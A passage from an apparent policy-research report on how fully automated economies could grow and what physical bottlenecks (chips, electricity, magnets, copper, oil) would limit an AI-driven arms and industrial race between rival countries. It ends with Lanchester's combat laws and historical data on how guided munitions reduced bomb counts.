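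*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats buildings and equipment separately. A two-year delay for buildings and none for equipment lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.49. The main estimate assumes delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

Those delays are shorter than construction times because builders commit materials gradually. A factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about six months on average. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Large US manufacturing projects have an average lead time of 25.6 months. If that meant a delay of about 13 months, the simple formula would give a rate of 0.48 per year and a doubling time of 17 months. Robot crews working day and night could shorten the delay.

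### Older recipes and disposable equipment

Today's production methods suit an economy where labour is expensive. For decades, American industry has replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. Binder finds that the maximum self-reproduction rate if labour were free has fallen by more than half since 1947.

An automated economy might therefore prefer a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest machinery to a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery. Robots would do the fifty jobs, and Binder estimates that they would cost about 8 percent of today's wages.

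Binder modelled an automated economy that could choose between production recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 in 97 of the 398 industries. Binder also removed offices and other facilities that only people need, assumed better management at average plants and allowed cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the central estimate of the growth rate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

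Cheap equipment makes sense at such speeds. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life.

Substitution between labour and machinery matters for this higher estimate, with robots now supplying the labour, but this doesn't show that thinking can replace machinery. The gain is also uncertain, because many products have changed too much to compare across decades. There was no 1947 method for making a lithography machine, and A might find few old methods that suit a modern guidance unit.

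Energy sets a separate limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each industry's payback time, the time its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself. This calculation includes what the industry needs indirectly from other industries. If one industry has a payback time of two years, the economy can't grow faster than 0.5 a year. With 2017 energy sources and no facilities for people, the maximum growth rate for the whole economy is 1.15 a year. If solar panels supply all the power, electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years and the maximum falls to 0.48 a year.

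Better technology could relax that limit. Binder sketches a solar grid whose parts last one year instead of 25, so they need much less material. Such a grid, including storage, 1,000 kilometres of power lines and the factories that make the parts, could double in about 16 days if those factories were close together. Some of the technology isn't in large-scale production yet, and vehicles, robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, so the 16 days are a limit for energy rather than a forecast for the whole economy.

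### Starting from the wrong mix

All these rates assume that the economy already has the best mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy instead starts with 75 machines making steel and only 25 making new machines, and that machines can't move between industries. At its initial pace, it can build only 25 machines in the first year, although it has far more steel than it needs.

The best plan is to put every new machine into machine building. Machine-building capacity then grows about 2.5-fold in the first year, while steel capacity shrinks by a tenth through wear. After 2.2 years the economy reaches the right mix with 241 machines in total. If it had started with the right mix, it would have 417 by then.

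The United States has a similar imbalance, with plenty of consumer goods and services but not much machinery. Binder modeled its transition with 71 industry groups, holding consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because these industries start small and receive so much investment. Construction takes longer, and electricity takes the longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. The table shows how many years electricity takes, not counting construction delays.

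| Electricity output | Plants run as today | Staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Delays averaging a few months extend the 2.4 years to about four, so Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save at most a few months, because people still use most of them and much of the rest, such as housing, is of little use to a factory.

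The timing depends surprisingly little on how much a country invests at the start. In a simpler version of Binder's model, the existing economy produces Y a year and puts a share s of that into a new automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at rate g. If each unit of yearly output needs c units of capital, the new sector becomes as large as the old economy after:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

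Binder gets about five years with s at 13 percent, roughly the share of US GDP that now goes into buildings and equipment, and about twelve years with s at 0.1 percent. Setting g to 0.6 and c to 3 gives similar results, 4.5 and 12.5 years. The smaller investment starts the new sector at 1/130 of the size, but at a rate of 0.6 it grows 130-fold in about eight years.

However, eight years is a very long time for a country with a rival. The investment share has a large effect on which country is ahead, even though it has only a small effect on when an economy doubles. If two countries of equal size start automating at the same time and one invests ten times as large a share, its automated sector stays ten times as large as the other's for as long as both grow at the same rate.

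### Conditions for copying

Growth this fast requires machines to do every essential job, or enough of them that people can handle the rest, and owners or governments to keep reinvesting. Forethought's interview with Binder explains that restraint may be unstable because a country that chooses slow growth falls behind one that doesn't. An arms race could absorb almost any amount of output, even though consumers might not want twice as many goods every year.

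Binder also treats each country as a closed economy, which leaves out any help from imports but assumes the country can make every input at home using American methods. That assumption is false for a country that imports its bearings or chips, and a blockade could stop its factories from copying themselves.

Suppose every new machine in the two-industry economy also needs a set of imported bearings, and the supplier sends only 20 sets a year. The economy can then build at most 20 machines a year. It grows until it has 200 machines, when 20 wear out each year and all new machines are replacements. A shortage of one input has capped an economy that would otherwise keep growing rapidly. The 398 industries in Binder's tables each combine many products, so the calculation could easily miss such a shortage.

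War damage slows copying in the same way as wear. If an enemy destroyed 30 percent of the machines each year, the economy with the best mix would grow at a rate of 0.35 a year instead of 0.65. If the enemy destroyed 65 percent each year, the economy would stop growing.

The calculation also assumes that AI good enough to replace all workers already exists. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an introduction to the same interview, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the input-output tables are good evidence of how much steel and machinery a factory needs but provide no evidence about when robots will be able to run one.

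### What a head start is worth

A two-year head start makes up for B's fourfold lead only if output at least doubles every year. The head start needed to close a gap is the natural logarithm of the gap, divided by the growth rate. For a fourfold gap, it is 46 years at ordinary growth of 3 percent, 4.3 years at Binder's 0.32, 2.3 years at 0.59 and 1.5 years at 0.95. Fast copying makes a large industrial lead much easier to overcome if the smaller country starts first.

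Starting early gives A a one-time gain, because once B automates too, both countries double every year and the ratio between them stays the same. A two-year head start lets A catch up with B, and a three-year head start makes A twice as large as B.

The slow transition makes the first few years less favourable to A. Suppose both countries have the same mix of industries as the United States, staff their plants day and night and face no construction delays. A starts two years before B but has not yet doubled its electricity output when B begins. By the time A's output has grown eightfold, almost five years after it started, B's has grown about 2.6-fold. A's output has grown about three times as much as B's, but A is still behind.

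A also has to choose between making weapons and building factories. Suppose that A's ten plants can either make 100 missiles each a year or spend the year doubling their number, ignoring the transition and all delays. In a two-year war, A makes 2,000 missiles whether it starts at once or expands for the first year. Over three years, expanding first raises the total from 3,000 to 4,000. But it also leaves A with no new missiles for the first year, when B could attack its factories. A country that expects a short war gains little from copying its plants.

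Because Binder's recipes are fixed, superior AI gives A no further advantage once both countries have fully automated. A's lead in AI therefore gives it only a head start in automating, plus any better recipes or faster construction methods it can keep to itself.

B might even start first. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI but still win the later industrial race. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries such as China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and permissive regulation, may play a larger part if progress depends on expanding the whole industrial chain behind AI. If B gets adequate AI soon after A and approves new factories faster, A could lose its head start before gaining much from it.

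### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

With equal growth rates, a country that is ahead never increases its share of world output. Tom Davidson examines what happens if larger economies grow faster in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once output can buy more labour, in the form of robots and AI, each increase in output may speed up the next. Davidson represents this with:

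Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.01, they initially grow at 60 and 40 percent a year. After one year their outputs are 150 and 67. After a year and a half they are 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 percent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

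Binder's fixed-recipe economies don't behave like this, because they grow at the same rate at any size. Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating, and output would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster for one country to end up with nearly everything. Accelerating growth also favours the larger economy, so if A and B automated at the same time, B's forty plants would pull further ahead of A's ten.

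If other countries trade freely with one another, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about 25 percent, so the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

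A single company would find it much harder. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To exceed the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, it would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years.

Even a bloc with more than half of world output can't stop trading without losing output, since no country makes everything that growth requires. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The largest economy would still be the largest, and if output was doubling every year, it could recover soon. This holds only if all sides lose about the same share of their output. A country that lost its only source of an essential machine might not recover until it learned to make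 one.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent new methods, while others can copy them, hire away the people who know them or take apart the products. This problem is worse for the leader because thinking and factories complement each other. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI to, say, German manufacturers and telling them how to build better robots in their existing plants. Those robots, and the factories that make the next ones, would then be in Germany.

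The US government could forbid such sales, but US companies would lose revenue and their customers might turn to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips. Some countries might refuse to join because a majority of the bloc's members could later outgrow the others in the same way. A shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

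A larger economy would not by itself give a country more advanced technology. Forethought suggests that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, since output has taken roughly that long to double in recent history. But this holds only if the growth comes from new technology. In Binder's model, a country can double its output by building a second copy of every factory, which would double its missile production without improving the missiles' design.

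## Which physical input would run short first

Binder's growth rates assume that every industry can expand together. A shortage of one input can hold back all the others, as the imported bearings did in the two-industry economy, so a country that wants to build quickly needs to know what it would run out of first. Four questions help to compare the candidates:

1. How much of the input exists now?
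2. How much of it could the country divert from other uses?
3. How long does new capacity take?
4. What could replace the input, and at what cost?

Supply, diversion and substitution together determine how much of a plan the country can carry out straight away:

coverage = (current supply + diverted supply) / need after substitution

Suppose A wants to make 2,000 missiles a year, each with 5 kilograms of rare-earth magnets. It needs 10 tonnes but has only 3. It takes 2 more from makers of electric cars, and its AI redesigns the missile's motors to use 4 kilograms instead of 5. A then has 5 of the 8 tonnes it needs, so its coverage is 0.63 and it can make 1,250 missiles. If every other input has higher coverage, magnets are the binding input until new capacity opens.

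Coverage doesn't show whether more money would help. In a queue, suppliers have promised their output to other customers, but a buyer who pays more or has a government order can go first. At a hard limit, nobody can increase total output within the period that matters. Prices rise in both cases, so a change in output is a better sign. Chip output has risen slowly. The research firm TechInsights finds that the chip market's growth comes mostly from higher prices and is only 11 percent in constant dollars. Sales of chip-making equipment are also growing slowly, it finds. It attributes part of the price rise to the shortage and the rest to lasting changes in the industry.

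### Memory chips as a worked example

AI data centres have caused a worldwide shortage of memory chips. In *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Gangwar (2026) reports estimates by the market research firm IDC that answer most of the four questions.

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND. A government that seized the rest could therefore at most double the supply for these buyers.

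Much of the diversion is already happening through prices. IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, almost 25 percent fewer than in 2025, and PC shipments to fall by a similar share. It expects the steepest drop in phones priced below $200, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Shipments of phone processors will fall too, by nearly 20 percent in 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*.

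IDC doesn't expect relief from new capacity until the second half of 2028, and some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. AI and server customers will probably get the first of the new supply.

To cope with the memory shortage, phone makers can look for other suppliers. Apple and Samsung are reportedly considering Chinese memory (Liang, 2026, *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*). The Chinese manufacturer CXMT is raising $4.3 billion to expand, which could ease the shortage, according to TechSoda's *The Semiconductor Supercycle*. AI developers can also use less memory by storing each number in a model in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the model's size, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

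Suppose total memory capacity is 100 units, and AI has 50 but needs 80. If higher prices move another 15 units from phones and PCs to AI, coverage rises to 65/80, or 0.81. If developers also cut their need by a fifth, to 64 units, the shortage disappears. Memory therefore causes waits and sharply higher prices that may last two years or more, but it isn't a hard limit, because much of the supply still goes to products that people could do without.

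Memory would hardly limit A's missile plants. If each missile carried as much memory as a phone, 1,000 missiles would need about a millionth of what goes into next year's phones. The memory shortage matters to A mainly because its AI runs in data centres.

### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

China's shortage of advanced chips is more severe. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and then estimated which Huawei chips would fill it. They put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

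The Huawei Horinger site draws about 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Matching Colossus 2 with the same equipment would take about 2.4 gigawatts, which China could supply. It would also take about 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them to all customers by the end of March 2026.

China has little room to divert chips from elsewhere. Huawei has already shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand at home exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Imports would help much more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Whether China gets them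 depends on US export policy.

An important part of the problem is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte, so the gap in computing output will be about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its computing output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

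Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by using more of them and more electricity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that abundant power makes it practical to link many chips with optical cables. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. This substitution works only up to a point. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with the same total computing speed, one of which has more than four times as many chips because most of its chips are weak. It argues that the country with more chips could not train the next generation of leading models, because its chips move data too slowly between one another and to and from memory.

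The machines that print the chips are even harder to obtain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It ships roughly 50 a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of industry commentary. If chipmakers had 300 machines, doubling their stock at that rate would take six years. To double it in two years, ASML and its specialized suppliers would have to triple their output immediately. After a chip factory gets its machines, engineers need another 12 to 18 months to raise the share of working chips.

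A country that already has EUV machines can switch them from phone chips to AI chips. China can't buy them, so its chipmakers expose each wafer several times on older machines to print finer patterns. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. If four exposures replaced one and each had a q of 0.98, about 8 percent of the product's value would be lost in that step alone. For China, lithography is close to a hard limit for the next few years.

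### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

Electricity is the more pressing shortage outside China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes energy supply and transmission as the main constraints on new AI data centres there. In its *Semiconductor industry outlook*, Deloitte expects AI data centres to need an additional 92 gigawatts of power by 2027.

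Many developers want gas turbines because a gas plant can run at any hour. GE Vernova, a large American turbine maker, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). If that backlog fills its factories until 2031, the company will deliver about 25 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the 92 gigawatts for data centres would take more than three years of its output.

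Governments can change the order of this queue. If the United States gave weapons plants priority, those plants could have turbines long before 2031, but other customers would wait longer. A backlog can also overstate demand, since some customers reserve turbines for plants they never build. Still, turbine production can't rise quickly, because few foundries can cast the hottest blades, which work in gas above their own melting point. Solar panels with batteries, nuclear plants and older gas plants kept open could replace some turbines.

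Transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and factories, are slow to make for a different reason. Manufacturers build most of the largest ones to order, and each needs special steel, a lot of copper winding and lengthy tests. Standard designs would help, because factories could build transformers in advance and utilities could move them from less urgent sites. Smaller transformers are easier to divert, for example from new housing.

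Connecting a factory to the grid takes approval as well as equipment. The utility first studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the factory often has to wait for upgrades. AI could speed up these studies and find places with spare capacity. A data centre might also connect sooner if it agreed to switch off during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. Goujon and colleagues want governments to streamline permits and connections and to expand production of grid equipment. A government at war could do much of the paperwork in weeks, but building new lines and substations would take longer.

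China faces much less of this shortage. Since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, according to SemiAnalysis. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's power build-out as a way to narrow the AI gap with the United States.

### Skilled trades, machine tools and magnets

New factories and power plants need electricians, welders and pipefitters. Many of these workers now build homes and offices, so a government could move them to urgent projects within months. Training new ones takes longer, and an American electrician's apprenticeship typically lasts four or five years. Builders can manage with fewer of them by assembling wiring and pipework in a factory, where each worker gets more done, and AI guidance could let less experienced people do more of the work. A shortage of these workers therefore eases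 over a few years, unless construction grows faster than the workforce.

Machine tools cut and shape the metal parts of most other machines. The car industry has a large stock of them, which a country could use to make weapons, as the United States did in the Second World War. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives lead times for new equipment that range from weeks for standard machinery to more than a year for specialized items. A shortage of ordinary machine tools would therefore be short-lived. The most precise ones are harder to replace because their bearings, spindles and controllers come from a small number of suppliers.

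A shortage of rare-earth magnets mainly threatens countries that depend on China. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and warn that its control over magnets and batteries could disrupt production of robots and vehicles elsewhere. Rare-earth reserves would last more than 230 years at today's rate of mining. But the dysprosium in heat-resistant magnets is a small part of the ore, so miners have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in material. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume.

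A sudden embargo would therefore impose a nearly hard limit for a year or two, which would ease as other countries built mines, refineries and magnet factories. Magnets are small, so stockpiling them is a cheap precaution. If A needs 10 tonnes a year and a new plant takes three years to build, 30 tonnes would cover the wait, or 24 tonnes if a redesign cuts magnet use by a fifth.

### Whether chips or electricity would run out first

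In Binder's model, electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand, and chips hardly matter because data centres are such a small part of output.

Some readers of Binder's series objected that leading-edge chip production is unusually complex and slow to expand, and that the industry tables may not show this. The tables are in dollars, so they don't show that a factory needs a particular lithography machine from a particular company. Binder replied that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity at once, but accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry. One reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings. Another suggested that only EUV lithography would be hard to expand, not the production of older chips.

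The dispute also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second match a human brain. Since people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. Replacing 150 million workers, roughly the whole US workforce, would take about 1.2 million servers with 9 million chips. They would draw about 14 gigawatts, equivalent to only about eight data centres like Colossus 2. If this estimate is right, the chips would be available long before an economy could double its electricity supply.

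But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the economy would need 900 million chips and about 1,400 gigawatts, several times average US electricity demand. There would then be severe shortages of both chips and electricity. More efficient AI would ease both.

People who study today's AI industry worry more about chips than Binder does. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that chip production takes longer to expand than power or data centres, according to the financial news service Longport. He points to processor factories, high-bandwidth memory, and the time needed to build and equip new chip plants. TBPN Digest also names chips as the main constraint through 2026.

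Patel describes an AI industry trying to grow much faster than the rest of the economy, whereas Binder asks what happens when the whole economy grows. An AI company can put a gas plant next to its data centre and needs only a small share of the country's electricity. An economy that doubles its steel mills, foundries and vehicle plants has to expand the entire electricity industry. If the country can buy chipmaking machines, chips are therefore likely to limit AI first, and electricity is likely to limit the factories that AI later builds.

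### When copper and oil would run out

An economy that keeps doubling would use up copper and oil much faster, though neither is about to run out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much harder they would become to extract as the economy grew.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's capital stock would therefore take about as much again, and miners would have to turn to poorer ore. Mining costs are roughly proportional to the amount of rock mined, so halving the share of copper in the ore roughly doubles the equipment needed per tonne of copper.

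| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore used | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

In rock that contains less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and aluminium motors are about 1.3 times larger. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

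The rate of mining is likely to limit copper supply before depletion does. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. At that rate, another 800 million would take 35 years, and doubling all capital in four years would require nearly nine times today's output. An automated economy wouldn't need to double everything, since it has little use for more houses, and it could use aluminium instead of copper. But copper could still run short, because new mines often take a decade or more to go from discovery to production, partly due to permits.

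Oil is different because people burn most of it. The world has already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, roughly half of what it can recover, and Binder estimates that about a third of the extracted oil went into building today's capital stock. Building a second capital stock of the same size is feasible and would take about another 500 billion barrels, plus what vehicles and industry burned in the meantime. An economy four times today's size would use up nearly all the remaining oil, and one five times today's size could not be built with today's methods.

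Gas would last longer, until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer still. Chemical plants can turn coal into liquid fuel, as Germany did on a large scale in the Second World War. But burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so a growing economy would probably have to switch to electricity. The table gives the maximum growth rate for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything, runs its plants day and night and has no construction delays.

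| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas that need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar panels with four hours of storage at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Four hours of storage wouldn't supply a grid through a winter night, so the last figure is too optimistic for solar power alone. Even so, running out of cheap oil would slow an automated economy rather than stop it. Moorhouse's interview with Binder likewise treats scarce raw materials as a cost, not a hard barrier.

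### The order in the United States and China

The United States and China lack different things, so each would run short of a different input first. The ordering below is a judgement based on this evidence and assumes that both countries are trying to expand AI and heavy industry at the same time.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | Grid connections, turbines and large transformers, then memory. Magnets come first if China stops selling them. | High-bandwidth memory and advanced chips |
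| Two to ten years | Power generation and grids, precise machine tools, skilled trades and possibly copper | EUV lithography, unless China develops its own, and possibly copper |
| Beyond ten years | Cheap oil, then high-grade copper ore | Cheap oil, then high-grade copper ore |

The American column assumes that allies keep supplying the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so a war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would immediately put chips at the top of the US list too. Goujon and colleagues rate a bloc that includes the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe as dominant in semiconductors, and argue that the United States can't match China's industrial scale alone.

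China's position could improve around 2030. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China might develop EUV lithography by then, just as power shortages in the United States become more serious, which would give China a good chance of overtaking the United States in AI. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think export controls make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

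Magnets, specialized machine tools and the workers to install them would probably limit A's missile production before chips did, because A needs far fewer advanced chips for missile guidance than for AI.

### Shortages that better design could ease

AI can ease a shortage most quickly where the missing input is partly thinking or permission, as with studies for grid connections. The software for Huawei's chips is another example. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unreliable and poorly documented. If better software raised the share of time each chip spends on useful work from 30 to 45 percent, China would get 50 percent more computing from its existing chips. AI that rewrites programs could plausibly achieve this in months.

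Memory is also a good target, because developers can shrink a model without building anything. Redesigned motors could use fewer or weaker magnets, and standard electrical transformers and factory-made wiring could save skilled labour. These changes take longer because manufacturers have to test new designs and change production lines. A larger ferrite motor may suit a factory pump but be too heavy for a missile.

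Lithography and turbines offer the least room for quick savings. Better process control would get more working chips from each lithography machine, and AI might shorten the 12 to 18 months that a new chip factory needs to reach a high yield. But a factory whose yield is already high can gain little this way. To print many more chips, it needs more machines or a new kind of chip that requires fewer exposures. AI can help a turbine maker cast fewer defective blades, but the maker still has to build each turbine before delivering it.

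## Better weapons or more weapons: how quality trades against quantity

So far, one of A's missiles has counted for as much as one of B's. If A's missiles hit more often, A needs fewer of them, and fewer factories to make them. How much better they have to be to make up for smaller numbers depends on how the two sides fight.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two simple models of how armies destroy each other. Let A and B be the numbers of units, such as tanks, on the two sides, and let a and b be how effective each side's units are at destroying enemy units.

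The square law is for aimed fire. Every unit can shoot at any enemy unit and picks a new target once it has destroyed the last one, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, which means that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². If B has three times as many tanks as A, B² is nine times A², so each of A's tanks has to be nine times as effective to match them. The factor is nine because three times as many guns are firing at A, and A also has three times as many targets to destroy.

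The linear law is for shelling an area without seeing the targets. The more units there are in the area, the more of them each shell hits, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Now aA − bB stays constant, so A's units need to be only three times as effective to match a force three times as large. B's extra units fire more shells but also give A's shells more targets. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) explains that the same law holds for a series of one-on-one duels, because B's extra units have to wait their turn.

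Suppose A has 100 tanks, B has 300, and each of A's is four times as effective as one of B's. A wins with 25 tanks left under the linear law, but B wins with 224 left under the square law. A's weapons would need to be four times as effective under the linear law, and 16 times under the square law, to offset a fourfold difference in numbers like that between the ten plants and the forty.

Effectiveness includes survival, so tanks that hit three times as often and withstand three times as many hits are nine times as effective. Good planning can also reduce how effective A's tanks need to be. If A manages to fight B's 300 tanks in three separate groups of 100, its tanks need to be only three times as effective, even under the square law. AI that finds and isolates parts of an enemy force could therefore help as much as a much better tank.

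Neither law fits history well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records of two large Second World War battles and found that neither law matched the losses particularly well, and that many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well. The Dupuy Institute (2016), which compiles data on past battles, counted nine tests that failed to establish the square law and gave hardly more support to the linear one. Real armies hide, retreat, run out of fuel and bring in reserves, none of which the equations include. The factors of three and nine help show why numbers can matter so much, but they can't predict who would win a war between A and B.

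### How guidance reduced the number of bombs

Bombing a bridge is simpler than fighting a battle because the bridge doesn't shoot back. The number of targets an air force destroys depends on how many bombs it drops and how likely each is to hit. Guidance greatly increased that likelihood, which makes guided bombs the clearest case of intelligence replacing mass.

Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives the number of unguided bombs needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting a target of about 18 by 30 metres from medium altitude. These numbers are calculations, not counts from raids. The typical miss is the distance from the target within which half the bombs land.

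| War | Typical miss | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1,000 metres | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 300 metres | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 120 metres | 176 | 44 |

The number of bombs needed to hit a small target is roughly proportional to the square of the distance by which they miss. If bombs land half as far from the target, they scatter over a quarter of the area, so each is about four times as likely to hit. Better aiming from the aircraft had therefore cut the number needed about fiftyfold before guided bombs were common. The first laser-guided bombs, which steer toward a spot of laser light on the target, typically missed by less than six metres.

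The bombing of bridges in Vietnam provides the best comparison between unguided and guided bombs, because the aircraft stayed the same. *To Bomb a Bridge* (Air Force Magazine, 2001) reports that F-4D fighters needed 200 tons of unguided bombs to destroy a bridge in 1965 but 12.5 tons of laser-guided bombs in 1972. This is a sixteenfold reduction in bomb tonnage, with similar reductions in flights, fuel and risk to crews.

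Guided bombs had a smaller advantage in later counts. Hallion reports that in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, it took an average of 2.8 guided or 6.6 unguided bombs to destroy each aim point. The gap was small partly because aircraft computers by then aimed unguided bombs well, and perhaps also because commanders saved guided bombs for harder targets.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, found no support for manufacturers' claim that one guided bomb was enough for one target in the 1991 Gulf War. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target it destroyed. The F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 41 to 60 percent of its bombs, not the reported 80 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* replied that an average of 2.2 guided weapons per destroyed target was still a tiny fraction of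 what earlier wars had required. The two averages probably differ because many of GAO's targets were whole sites with several aim points. Even by GAO's figures, destroying a target took far less bombing than in the Second World War, though the reduction was smaller than the several-thousandfold one that a single bomb per target would mean.

Guided bombs also need equipment that unguided ones don't. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, notes that a guided weapon is wasted without precise information about its target, which comes from radars, aircraft and satellites. The GPS satellites that guide many American bombs are so expensive to maintain that, as of 2007, only the United States had been able to sustain such a system worldwide since the Cold War. An air force that needs fewer bombs therefore has to use some of the factory capacity it saves to make sensors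 and satellites.

### How fast recent wars used up guided weapons

In 2026, the United States used guided weapons against Iran much faster than its factories could replace them. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down ballistic missiles, while Tomahawk and JASSM are long-range missiles that strike ground targets. The table combines estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mostly from its *Last Rounds?* and *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The range of estimates for Patriots comes from Small Wars Journal (2026). The THAAD figure is the fall in the US stock by late July, calculated from numbers in Stars and Stripes (2026). The other figures cover the 39 days before the April ceasefire.

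| Weapon | Used | Output per year | Planned output per year | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
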